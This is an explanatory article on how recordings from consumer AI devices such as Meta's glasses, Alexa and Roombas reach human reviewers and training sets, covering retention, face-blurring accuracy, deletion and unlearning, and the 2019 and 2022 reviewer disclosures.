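# Consent to human review and AI training on recordings made by consumer AI devices

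## The devices, the recordings and the permissions at issue

Smart glasses have a camera, microphones, small speakers and a link to an AI assistant. Suppose a shopper wearing Meta's Ray-Ban model asks which jars on a supermarket shelf contain nuts. The glasses take a photograph, Meta's software analyses it, and the shopper hears an answer through the speakers. The photograph never appears in the shopper's camera roll, but Meta stores it, and contractors may later look at it and label what it shows so that Meta can train its AI systems, according to Engadget's guide *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* Meta says it filters such material to help keep identifying details from reviewers. If another customer was reaching for a jar, the contractor may still see part of that person.

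The shopper agreed to something beforehand, perhaps by tapping through a setup screen or accepting a privacy policy, but the other customer did not agree to anything. It is hard to say in general what the shopper's agreement covers, because one picture can be used for several purposes and devices differ a good deal in when they record.

### What the devices are and when they record

CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium by the French data protection authority for G7 regulators, describes several grades of smart glasses. Basic models play music and handle calls, mostly without AI. Standard models, the most common on the consumer market, add a voice assistant and often a camera. More elaborate models also have a screen. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported that the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which Hamburg's data protection commissioner took apart for a report in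 September 2026, have a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera and five microphones.

eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* explains that glasses of this kind normally record when the wearer presses a button or speaks a command. A photo or video that the wearer takes for the gallery stays on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares it or has switched on cloud storage, a Meta spokesperson told Engadget. But a picture that the glasses take so that the assistant can respond (an assistant capture) goes to Meta. A wearer who has read that gallery photos stay private could easily assume the same of assistant captures.

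Smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo, like many phone assistants, keep a microphone on all day but are supposed to record only on command. According to Amazon, the Echo compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa", and starts streaming audio to the cloud when it detects a match. Sometimes it detects a match when nobody has said the word, and records whatever the household is saying. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* call this a "false wake"; the general term is false activation. The Hamburg investigators found false activations rare on Meta's glasses, though a similar-sounding word such as "metamorphosis" could cause one. Echo owners can prevent them by pressing a button that cuts power to the microphones, but they can't talk to Alexa while the microphones are off.

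Audio pendants and clip-on recorders are the main group that records continuously. In October 2026 Amazon introduced two of them, the $75 Bee Frontier and the $100 Bee Eclipse, which continuously record, transcribe and analyse conversations, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026). The owner wears the Frontier and attaches the Eclipse to a phone. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) lists several rivals. The $129 Friend listens constantly so that it can send its owner unprompted messages. The $89 Omi runs conversations through ChatGPT, so the speech reaches another company's model. Forristal also mentions a cheaper Bee pendant with a mute button, which lets the owner stop the recording. Other recorders, mostly for meetings, start and stop only when someone presses a button.

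Home cameras and video doorbells fall in between. Many start when a sensor detects movement, so a visitor or a child can set off the recording without giving any command, and some run all the time. Household robots, such as vacuum cleaners that steer by camera, take in pictures whenever they are moving, but the pictures are not necessarily kept. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry's association, distinguishes between capturing, processing and storing, and applies the distinction to household robots, among other devices. A robot can use a frame to avoid a chair leg and discard the frame a moment later. Bitkom represents manufacturers, who gain if regulators treat an active camera as something less than a recording, but the distinction is real, and an onlooker who sees an active camera can tell very little about whether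 its pictures will be kept.

Whether a device records on command or continuously affects consent. A user who gives a command can first consider what is in view or who is talking. The owner of a continuous recorder decides once, at setup, and that decision has to cover months of conversation that nobody could have foreseen.

### Why the recordings leave the device

A cheap chip can detect a single wake word, but answering an open question about a photograph usually takes a much larger model than smart glasses can run. CNIL's compendium mentions that limited processing power and battery life can restrict even security measures such as encryption on smart glasses. It also describes an augmented-reality app for reminding people about tasks and objects around the house, which uses local and cloud processing for heavier work such as distinguishing people and objects from the background.

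Recordings often pass through a connected phone. Meta's glasses can save recordings on the phone or send them through it directly to Meta for processing by AI, according to an April 2026 letter about glasses in a hospital from the data protection commissioner of the German state of Thuringia (TLfDI, *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst*, 2026). The two routes look much alike to the wearer.

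Where a voice command is processed depends partly on the company's product decisions, not just on hardware. Amazon used to let some customers have commands processed on the speaker itself, but it withdrew that choice and now sends every command to its cloud, according to WashU (Washington University in St. Louis). This matters because a reviewer can only listen to recordings that reach the company. Once the company has a recording to answer a command, it can later pass that same copy to a reviewer or add it to a training set.

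### Three uses of one recording

Once the photograph of the shelf is on a server, the company can do at least three things with it.

- It can answer the request: software analyses the picture, and the assistant replies.
- It can submit the picture to human review, in which an employee or contractor looks at a recording, listens to it or reads its transcript.
- It can use the picture for AI training, which means adjusting a model with recordings, transcripts or labels that people have made from them.

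Human review and AI training often happen together in annotation, where workers called annotators label recordings or rate an assistant's answers so that a company can train or test a model. The technology site UploadVR reports that contractors rate whether some of the responses from the assistant on Meta's glasses are useful or accurate, and that Meta uses the ratings over time to improve later responses. Review and training can easily happen separately, though a company might understandably describe both as a single activity called "improving our products".

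An assistant can answer a request without human review of the recording or AI training on it. The Indian version of Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) states that voice controls still work when users switch storage off. Meta then deletes the recording and transcript immediately after processing, shows the recording to no reviewer and does not use it for improvement. Google announced a similar policy for pictures in November 2026. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when a wearer of Google's new glasses asks the Gemini assistant about a scene, Google does not use the image for AI training. These are the companies' own undertakings, but they show that neither company considers training on a request technically necessary to answer it.

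Human review can happen without training. A moderator may watch a reported clip to decide whether to suspend an account, or a contractor may score a hundred answers to find out how often the assistant is wrong. Neither task requires changing a model, although the contractor's scores may well also be used for training.

A speech model can learn from recordings that no person has heard or transcribed. The training software hides a stretch of audio, the model predicts what is missing, and the software checks the prediction against the original audio. A company may also use one model, rather than a person, to label recordings for training another. In both cases, the user's voice still contributes to a commercial product.

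A recording can be reviewed and used for training even if the user never made a request. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) for the United States says that Meta stores voice recordings even when the user activated the assistant by accident, and deletes them within 90 days after its systems recognise the mistake. Until Meta detects the mistake, the recording is part of the material it stores for improvement.

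People may reasonably accept one of these uses and object to another, which a single yes or no cannot express. Someone may be content for software to analyse footage of their bedroom but appalled at the idea of a contractor looking at it. Another person may not mind a stranger hearing them ask about the weather but object to a company using the recording to build products. *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), by the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that many consumers take "AI" to mean that only software handles their data, although commercial systems often depend partly on human review, annotation and auditing.

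### Why companies have people look at all

The most ordinary reason for human review is to check answers. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* gives the example of a customer who asks for the weather in Austin and gets the weather in Boston. The software may be unable to detect the mistake, since the Boston forecast is itself valid, but a person who listens to the request can supply the right city. Amazon says people review "an extremely small sample" of requests. Meta's American notice gives a similar example, in which a reviewer checks whether the glasses played the next song after the command "Hey Meta, next song". It adds that reviewers are particularly helpful with speech that machines are likely to misinterpret, and that Meta wants its products to handle local dialects and accents.

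Annotators also label data to train models. An annotator given the supermarket photograph might draw a box around each jar and type what is in it, and a model trained on a great many such pictures becomes better at recognising jars. Companies also investigate abuse. Meta lists responding to possible abuse or policy violations among its uses of data from glasses and wrist devices, and a Q&A about the glasses on the retailer Sunglass Hut's site describes enforcement that follows reports from users. Finally, reviewers help to deal with faults. According to Meta's Indian notice, reviewers and machine learning work together to "improve, troubleshoot and train" products, which would include finding out why a command failed.

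These reasons justify different amounts of review. An engineer fixing a fault may need only one recording, from a customer who has complained, and can ask that customer for permission at the time. Someone investigating abuse can hardly wait for the suspect to agree. Labelling requires many varied recordings for as long as the company keeps developing the model. A reason that strongly supports one kind of review therefore gives only weak support to another, even where a privacy policy mentions both in the same sentence.

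It is also unclear how much human review an assistant needs. Amazon scientists have described training speech recognition on synthetic data (artificial examples generated by an algorithm) and taking steps to rely less on supervised learning, in which people provide the correct answers. This weakens the claim that reviewers must listen to customers' recordings but doesn't refute it, because someone still has to check whether the system understands real people in their homes.

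### Permissions, defaults and bystanders

Opt-in and opt-out settings offer the user the same options but differ in the default, which is what happens if the user does nothing. Under an opt-in, a use of the recording stays off until the user allows it. Under an opt-out, the use is on until the user finds the setting and turns it off. One product can have both. Under Meta's Indian notice, Meta stores audio recordings only if the user turns this on, but it stores transcripts by default until the user objects.

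Bundled consent is a single agreement covering several uses that the user cannot accept or refuse separately. If the shopper can have the jars identified only by pressing a button that also permits human review and AI training, pressing it shows that the shopper wanted the jars identified but gives little evidence of whether they accept the review or the training. CNIL's compendium reports that regulators doubt the quality of consent to connected devices when a company includes it in general terms or makes it a condition of using the product.

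These permissions assume that someone sees the settings, normally the wearer for glasses and pendants, and whoever set up the device for a speaker. A bystander is anyone else the device records, including spouses, children, flatmates, colleagues and guests, some of whom live with the device every day. Recording them is often unavoidable. Under Meta's American notice, background sound is part of a voice interaction. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the EDPB, the board that brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, warns that some glasses can pick up background conversations in which the wearer takes no part. Bystanders who never see the app can't use it to opt out, and if the wearer opts in, that shows only what the wearer wants.

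The subject drew wide attention in 2026, after workers in Kenya told two Swedish newspapers about intimate footage from Meta's glasses (Fortune, 2026). The arguments since then have largely been about what users had already accepted. One question is whether a tap on a setup screen, an unchanged setting or an unread privacy policy amounts to agreement that strangers may examine a recording and that a company may train AI on it. Another is whether a user can agree to any of this on behalf of the other people recorded.

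## How a recording reaches a reviewer and a training set, and what deletion undoes

A wake-word detector is a small program that runs on the device all day and compares incoming sound with a stored pattern. On one Amazon Echo, the model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB, according to *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of smart speakers that activate by accident. No audio leaves the speaker until the detector finds a match. After that, the recording can be uploaded, stored, reviewed, labelled and used for training.

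### From the trigger to the server

The detector gives each stretch of sound a score, and the manufacturer chooses how high the score must be before the device starts recording. A low threshold lets television dialogue set the device off, while a high one makes the device fail to respond to its owner. No threshold removes both errors, so a device that responds reliably will sometimes activate by mistake. Manufacturers have added a second check on their servers, which can stop the assistant from acting on a misheard word, but the device has to upload the audio before that check can run.

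On glasses, a false activation can also produce a picture. Wearers of Meta's glasses originally had to say "look and tell me" before the assistant would use the camera. Since an update in late 2024, the assistant has inferred from the request whether it needs a picture, so "what kind of plant is this?" is enough. UploadVR points out that this made unintended pictures far more likely. The glasses may detect the wake word when nobody has said it, treat the next remark as a question about the surroundings and photograph whatever the wearer is facing. During a Live AI session, a continuous conversation with the assistant, the upload can include video.

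The glasses store a photo meant for the gallery until the wearer imports it into Meta's phone app, which caches it briefly and saves it to the phone's photo library, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. Sending the photo by voice command may still require uploading it to Meta, which deletes the upload after 30 days, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Meta told Engadget that it does not train AI on the content of wearers' photos and videos, whether or not they use Meta's cloud storage.

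The other way a private photo can reach reviewers is for the wearer to ask Meta AI about it. Meta (2026) treats that as sharing the photo in its answers to common questions about the glasses. Meta AI's policies then apply to the photo, according to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, and those policies allow contractors to review it.

### Transcription and storage

On the server, speech recognition software turns the audio into text, and the assistant works from the text and any accompanying picture. One question can leave a sound file, a transcript, a picture, the assistant's answer and technical details such as the length of the audio. The software may write down words that nobody said or include a remark from someone across the room, and a person who reads only the transcript can't tell. If the company erases the sound file but keeps the transcript, it still has a record of the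 conversation.

Under its US voice notice, in effect since 22 July 2025, Meta stores recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year to improve its products. The 90-day limit for false activations starts when Meta's systems detect the mistake, so if they detect it on day 200, Meta has until day 290 to delete the recording. If they never detect it, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year, like any other.

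Other data has no fixed retention limit. The glasses' sensors produce data about the device, its surroundings and how the wearer uses it. Meta (2025) states in a disclosure under the European Union's Data Act that it decides case by case how long it needs this data.

| Material | Where it goes | How long Meta keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery photo, cloud storage off | Glasses, then phone | Meta does not receive it unless the wearer shares it |
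| Gallery photo, cloud storage on | Meta's servers | 30 days |
| Voice recording and transcript (US) | Meta's servers | Up to one year |
| Recognised false activation (US) | Meta's servers | Up to 90 days after recognition |
| Sensor and usage data (EU) | Meta's servers | As long as Meta decides it needs the data |

### Who picks the recordings

Companies hold far more recordings than people could check, so they take samples. A random sample is the right way to measure how often an assistant fails, but to improve the assistant, a company learns more from recordings that were difficult for its software. Meta gives this reason for using reviewers.

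The voice notice gives no sampling rate or rule for choosing recordings. If Meta does favour difficult ones, its sample probably contains a disproportionate share of whispering, background conversation and false activations, which are the recordings that the people in them least expected anyone to hear.

### What filtering removes

Meta changes the pitch of a voice recording before a reviewer hears it, and restricts reviewers to controlled and monitored systems. The changed pitch makes a colleague's voice harder to recognise, but the reviewer still hears any name, address or diagnosis that someone says.

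Software can remove names from a transcript, but a study of smartwatches suggests that the remaining text still contains a good deal that is particular to one person. *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaced names of people and organisations with tags in transcripts from 14 participants. A language model then found patterns in how each participant behaved in conversation and predicted what that person would do next. Predictions based on the participant's own patterns scored 0.597 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.460 when the researchers swapped in another participant's patterns. The study did not try to identify anyone.

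For pictures, Meta's filter includes blurring faces and licence plates, though workers who reviewed the footage have said that it fails. Usually, face-blurring software has a detector that marks each region it takes for a face and gives it a confidence score, then blurs every region that scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold leaves more faces unblurred but blurs fewer regions that aren't faces, a trade-off similar to the one for wake words.

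Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured that trade-off in *RoboCap-10k*, using footage from their dataset of 10,000 hours of video recorded by workers wearing a hat with six cameras. Standard face detectors, trained on eye-level photographs, missed many of the faces, so the researchers trained their own. At the threshold they chose, it found 77.3% of the 1,336 faces in a test set, but only 51.1% of the smallest ones. A lower threshold would have found 87.7% of the faces, but with four times as many false alarms. Each false alarm blurs something that is not a face, often the hands or the object in them, which robot developers need to see. The researchers chose the higher threshold even though they describe a missed face as "a privacy failure". A company training an assistant to recognise objects has the same reason to blur less.

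Those percentages are for single frames. The researchers then used software to track each face through the video, so a face missed in one frame is still covered if the detector found it in nearby frames. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, also needed tracking because a blurring tool made for this kind of footage could miss faces that were side-on or partly hidden. AI assistants often capture only a single still image, so tracking can't be used to cover a face the detector missed.

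None of these rates can be assumed to hold for Meta's glasses. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) used a standard detector called RetinaFace, which found over 99% of faces in a sample of typical frames and over 87% in an audit of the hardest sessions. Hughes and colleagues found that RetinaFace, at the stricter setting, detected about 25% of faces in the footage from the hats. Camera position and lighting evidently affect accuracy a great deal, so a company's accuracy figure is of little use to an outsider unless the company measured it on pictures from its own device. A filter may also miss some groups of people more often than others. Most of the detectors considered for *The Visual Experience Dataset* did worse on faces that were not white or not adult.

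A person may still be recognisable even if their face is perfectly blurred. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that body shape, clothing, silhouette and movement can still be used to re-identify them, and proposes replacing the whole visible person. The wearer of a camera can be identified without appearing in the video at all. In *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, Hoshen and Peleg (2014) identified wearers from a few seconds of camera motion while they walked, with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. This method requires video and does not work on a single still.

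People also want much more than faces hidden, and their preferences vary. For *EgoVeil* (2026), ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and then marked the regions of their own footage that they wanted obscured, first in selected frames and then in the full clips. A general filter for faces and license plates does not account for these preferences.

### A worked example with invented figures

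Companies rarely publish the numbers needed to estimate how many identifiable people their reviewers see. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

Suppose that wearers of some brand of glasses make one million assistant captures a day. The company samples 0.1% for human review, which is 1,000 pictures. Of these, 20% show people, so 200 pictures go through the blurring software with someone in them. The software fails on 5% of those pictures:

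1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10

Reviewers see a recognisable person in ten captures a day, or 3,650 a year. The company could truthfully describe this as a daily event or as one in every 100,000 captures.

The result depends heavily on the failure rate. If the software failed on 22.7% of the pictures, the share of faces that Hughes and colleagues' detector missed in single frames, about 45 identifiable captures a day would get through. Failures are also more likely in pictures of several people. If each of the 200 pictures showed three people, and the software missed each face independently with a probability of 5%, it would miss at least one face in about 14% of the pictures (1 − 0.95³), or about 29 a day. The 190 correctly blurred pictures in the original example still show reviewers somebody's body, home or workplace.

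A small sampling rate also protects regular users less than it seems to. If a company reviews one in a thousand pictures, chosen at random, someone who takes ten a day, or 3,650 a year, has a 0.999 to the power of 3,650 chance of having none reviewed that year. That is about 2.6%, which leaves a 97% chance that a reviewer will look at one or more of them. Amazon's assurance that people review "an extremely small sample" of Alexa requests could be true even if most heavy users have had something reviewed.

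### What annotators do with a recording

An annotator may draw boxes around objects in an image, such as jars on a shelf. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* lists this among the tasks of workers at Meta's former subcontractor in Nairobi. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that the same workers described and categorised what was in images and videos. For speech, an annotator usually listens to the recording and corrects the transcript.

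Reviewers also rate what the assistant did, such as whether the glasses took a photo when asked, according to Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*. A reviewer generally needs to see a picture to rate an answer about it.

Annotators routinely label people in the background. "Person" is an ordinary category, like "jar" or "shelf", so an annotator told to mark everything in the supermarket photograph will draw a box around the customer reaching for a jar. A written description might read "a woman in a green coat takes a jar from the shelf". Neither label names the customer, but she has still become a training example because of where she was standing.

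Some labeling tasks require annotators to see people's faces. To build their face detector for blurring footage, Hughes and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours of video in which annotators had drawn boxes around unblurred faces. A company that wants its blurring filter to work on pictures from its own glasses needs similar material, though it could get this from volunteers instead of customers.

Several people may also view one recording. In the same project, a second person checked every division of the footage into episodes and sent back any that failed. These checks are good practice for a dataset, but they mean that more strangers see each recording. They can also miss mistakes, and a model trained on a wrong label will learn something false.

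### How labels enter a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it gives for an input. In supervised training, software feeds the model a picture and compares its prediction with the annotator's label. It expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

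The gradient describes how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Training software uses it to adjust the weights, and repeats this for millions of examples, usually in batches. The picture of the shelf changes a great many weights by a minute amount. Afterwards the model normally contains no file of the picture, and every later example adjusts the same weights again.

Ratings usually affect the assistant less directly. A company can train one model to predict which answers reviewers will rate highly, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. A reviewer's rating of one answer can therefore influence answers to wearers whose recordings no reviewer has seen.

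Testing uses the same labels without changing any weights. The company keeps some labelled recordings out of training, runs the finished model on them and counts the errors. Developers like to compare each new version on the same examples, so a recording in a test set can be useful for years, and the company has a reason to keep it much longer than it takes to train a single model.

### What deletion reaches

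According to Meta's voice notice, deleting a voice recording from Meta's app also deletes the transcript and the data associated with that interaction, and Meta stops using them to improve its products. This covers only future use, and the notice contains no promise to correct a model that has already learned from the recording. Deletion also cannot erase a reviewer's memory of what they heard.

Labels are less certain to be deleted. A label, such as a box or a description, is often stored in a separate file and linked to the recording by a number. The company can follow that link and delete both. But if it has already copied the label into a finished training set, or removed the link to anonymise the data, it may have no way to find the label when someone later asks for it to be deleted.

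In September 2026 Meta gave wearers of its glasses a setting that stops it from storing assistant captures. The setting affects only later captures and does not cover text descriptions of images that AI has written, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). Material derived from a picture can therefore outlast the wearer's decision to turn storage off. A written description of a bedroom is less intrusive than a photograph, but it may still contain the fact that the wearer wanted to keep private.

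Only the wearer has these controls. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) reports that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta in October 2026 to ask, among other things, whether people captured by the glasses can have their data deleted. To carry out such a request, a company would probably have to search its stored pictures for the person's face, which would create another privacy problem.

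#### Retraining

The only sure way to remove a recording's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that recording. This may be practical for a small wake-word detector. But training a large model that answers questions about pictures can cost many millions of dollars, and no company will do that because a single customer deleted a recording.

One way to reduce the retraining is to divide the training data into, say, twenty parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. After a deletion, the company has to retrain only the model whose part contained the deleted data. But each model learns from much less data, and the combination is usually less accurate than one model trained on everything.

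A company can also wait until its next training run and leave the deleted recordings out then. Companies replace their models often, so one that does this will eventually honour the request. This seems to me the most realistic promise a company could make, but it has a gap.

 

Developers often train a new model partly on an older model's answers or labels, which can pass on some of what the older model learned from the deleted recording.

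#### Approximate unlearning and memorisation

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. A common method runs training backwards on the unwanted examples, changing the weights to raise the loss on them, while ordinary training on other examples keeps the model useful. The company needs the recording to do this, so it cannot erase the file first, even though the user would probably want that.

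Knowledge removed by unlearning can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that language models retained, after unlearning, an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight with only four bits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the share rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights only slightly, and rounding erased many of those changes. The experiments used text, not pictures from glasses, but they give good reason to doubt a company's claim that unlearning is equivalent to deletion.

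How much this matters depends on whether the model could reproduce the recording. Models sometimes memorise training data closely enough to repeat it. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, although the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. Famous books appear in training data many times, which makes memorisation more likely. A model is much less likely to memorise one photograph of a supermarket shelf among millions.

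The privacy risk also depends on the type of model. A speech recogniser produces text, and a model that draws boxes around objects produces coordinates and categories, so neither has an obvious way to play back a voice or show a face. A model that generates speech or images does. For most captures, then, the stored file and the people who can open it are probably a larger privacy risk than the trained model. A user who objects to the company profiting from the recording still has a complaint, because the company keeps the benefit of training on it whether or not the model can reproduce it.

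### What could replace customers' recordings

If the device itself answers the request and uploads nothing, no reviewer can see the recording. The user gives up the larger models that run on servers, and probably some battery life. The company can no longer see what goes wrong in real use.

A device can also hold back the most sensitive material itself. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of research on wearable cameras, describes a system called PlaceAvoider that recognises rooms the user has listed, such as a bathroom, so that the user can avoid sharing pictures taken there. Another approach withholds pictures that contain a screen. These filters also make mistakes, but when they run on the device, the pictures they catch never reach the company.

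Meta has considered another way to upload less. According to SiliconANGLE, a prototype would extract metadata from images and audio and store it instead of the recordings, though the metadata could still include exact locations. A company that keeps only this metadata also cannot check the original recording to see whether the software interpreted it correctly.

Paid volunteers are the most direct replacement. The wearers in Hughes and colleagues' dataset signed consent forms and were paid on top of their wages. But they were recording at work under an agreement with their employer, so they may not have been entirely free to refuse. The dataset also contains hardly any household activity, which is much of what a home assistant has to interpret.

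The smartwatch study did record daily life. Each of its 14 participants wore the watch for 7 to 10 days and received $100. Samaradivakara and colleagues deleted the raw audio after processing and let participants remove from the transcripts anything they did not want to share. On average, participants removed 0.16%. They may have had little to hide, or they may not have read carefully through some 70 hours of their own conversation. Other speakers accounted for 43% of the utterances, and the study relied on participants to tell those people about the recording and ask for their consent.

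Synthetic recordings let developers avoid directly using recordings of real people. They also come with accurate labels, because the software that generates a scene has a list of what it put there. But a generator produces variations on what it has learned, so a developer who tests only on its output will not find out how a device handles an accent or a badly lit kitchen that the generator never produces. The generator usually learned from real recordings, so there is still the question of whether the people in those recordings consented.

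AI can also do much of the labelling. In RoboCap-10k, human annotators checked captions for 1,000 hours of video against the footage. Hughes and colleagues used the results to tune an automatic system, which captioned the remaining 9,000 hours, although people still looked at footage for other purposes. They acknowledge that they did not use the human checks to correct the captions they released, so errors went uncorrected. AI labelling also reduces only human review of recordings, not their use in AI training.

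A company could combine these methods: volunteers supply recordings from ordinary homes, people label a portion, and software labels the rest. This would probably replace most routine review of customers' recordings, but it would cost more and slow progress on rare accents and unusual situations. An engineer diagnosing why one customer's glasses keep misfiring, or a moderator investigating a report of abuse, would still need the actual recordings. They need very few, though, and the engineer can ask the customer first.

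## What reviewers have seen and heard

Most of what the public knows about human review comes from workers who described it to journalists, often after signing nondisclosure agreements. Companies have usually confirmed that the work exists but disputed its scale or how private the recordings are.

### Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri in 2019

On 10 April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people to listen to recordings from Echo speakers in customers' homes and offices. They transcribed and annotated the recordings to help Alexa understand speech better. Bloomberg's sources were seven people who had worked on the programme, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to “improve the customer experience”*. The reviewers were a mix of contractors and full-time employees, and they worked in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India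 and Romania.

The reviewers occasionally heard things that customers would rather have kept private. Nexa Center's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*, an Italian research centre's digest of the report, mentions a woman singing off-key in the shower and a child screaming for help. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. When workers asked for guidance on such recordings, the answer was that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere, according to Truthdig's *Is Your Smart Speaker Listening In on You?*

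Each recording came with the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some team members could also see customers' geographic coordinates. *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (Price, 2019) noted that they could type these into mapping software and find the customer's home. Amazon replied to the original report that it took security seriously and annotated only "an extremely small sample" of recordings. Two reviewers told Bloomberg that users often asked Alexa whether anyone else was listening.

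Three months later the Belgian broadcaster VRT had stronger evidence, because its reporters heard the recordings themselves. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor showed them the system reviewers used to listen to Google Assistant clips. According to VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, the reporters listened to more than 1,000 excerpts. In 153 of them, or at most 15%, nobody had said "Okay Google". These false activations had recorded bedroom conversations, furious arguments, parents talking to their children and business calls. One source had transcribed a clip of a woman in obvious distress. Reviewers had no clear guidelines for such cases, and their only specific instructions concerned account numbers and passwords.

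Google had replaced user names with serial numbers, but people said enough in the recordings for VRT to trace some of them and play them their own voices. A couple in the town of Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers could also unintentionally learn who was speaking, because they had to look up the spelling of unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook. Google also did not distort the voices, although Meta now does.

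Google told VRT that the work was crucial to developing speech technology, and that the clips were not linked to identifying information. The second claim was true, at most, of the account data. Google also admitted that a partner in the Netherlands had leaked the audio, according to SiliconANGLE's *Privacy fail* (2019). The leak informed the public, but it also showed that a contractor could pass customers' recordings to outsiders.

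Google's system sent reviewers commands that its software had found hard to analyse, and VRT heard only what its source could show it, so VRT's 15% does not measure how often Google's speakers activated by mistake. The figure does fit the suspicion that false activations make up a disproportionate share of what reviewers hear.

The Guardian's report on Apple's Siri, in late July 2019, relied on one anonymous source. iMore's *Accidental Siri recordings may reveal your private information* reports the source's claims that contractors who graded Siri's responses regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, and that the recordings came with data showing the user's location, contacts and apps. Pixel Envy's *Contractors Also Listen to Some Siri Audio Without Users’ Explicit Knowledge* records Apple's reply that it did not associate requests with a user's Apple ID and that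 reviewers worked in secure facilities. Both accounts can be true, since a recording can come with contacts and location data but no Apple ID.

A former Siri contractor gave the Irish Examiner a less alarming account. The recordings lasted a few seconds and were mostly commands, with occasional personal data or fragments of conversation, according to *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*, a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Apple had suspended the grading by then, and it announced changes to the programme on 28 August in *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019).

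What the companies had told customers beforehand matters as much to consent as what the reviewers heard. Amazon's marketing and privacy materials did not directly acknowledge that people listened to recordings, according to TidBITS's *Amazon Workers May Be Listening to Your Alexa Conversations*. VRT found the same omission in Google's terms, although they disclosed that Google stored recordings, and the Guardian found it in Apple's privacy documents. A customer who had read all of this material would still not have known there was human review to refuse.

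### What the companies' percentages mean

Google and Apple each gave a figure for the share of recordings they reviewed, and workers described how many clips they got through.

| Assistant | Share reviewed, according to the company | Workload, according to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | "An extremely small sample" | Up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift |
| Google Assistant | About 0.2% of audio fragments | About 1,000 clips a week, for one contractor |
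| Siri | Less than 0.2% of requests | More than 1,000 recordings a shift |

Fox News reported the Google contractor's workload, and AppleInsider's *Apple announces plans to improve Siri's privacy protections for users* reported Apple's figure of less than 0.2%. A month before Apple gave that figure, Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) put the share at less than 1% of daily activations. The two figures are consistent, but the earlier one allows for up to five times as much review.

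These percentages are small because the companies handle so many recordings. An Alexa reviewer who handled 1,000 clips in nine hours spent about 32 seconds on each, and a thousand such reviewers would review a million clips a day. At Google's rate, a household whose speaker made 2,000 recordings a year would have had about four of them reviewed.

### The robot vacuum testers

Smart speaker owners could fairly say that nobody had told them about human review. It was less clear that people who tested robot vacuums for iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, could say the same, because they had signed agreements to be recorded.

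In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review on 15 screenshots of pictures that Roombas had taken inside homes in 2020. One series showed a woman sitting on a toilet, and another picture showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor with his face clearly visible. iRobot had shared the footage with Scale AI, a company that organises data labelling, and gig workers in Venezuela had posted the images in online groups where they discussed their work.

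iRobot confirmed that its robots had taken the pictures. It said the machines were development models, with modifications that it had never sold to consumers, and that it had given them to employees and paid collectors. These testers had acknowledged in writing that the robots would send video to iRobot for training. Each robot carried a green sticker warning that it was recording, and iRobot expected the testers to remove anything sensitive from the room, including children. It did not let the magazine see the agreements.

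MIT Technology Review published a follow-up in January 2023, after nearly a dozen people who had tested products for iRobot came forward. They felt misled because they had understood that they were helping to test a product, and they said iRobot had not made clear that people would look at images from inside their homes.

The pictures are better evidence than any worker's recollection, and iRobot accepted that they were genuine. They are weak evidence of how often reviewers saw such images, because iRobot had shared more than two million images with Scale AI. They are most useful for examining consent. A tester could agree to let a robot film the house, and even to let iRobot train software on the footage, without realising that strangers would look at it. No tester had agreed to the images appearing on social media, and no wording in iRobot's agreement could have prevented a worker from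 taking a screenshot.

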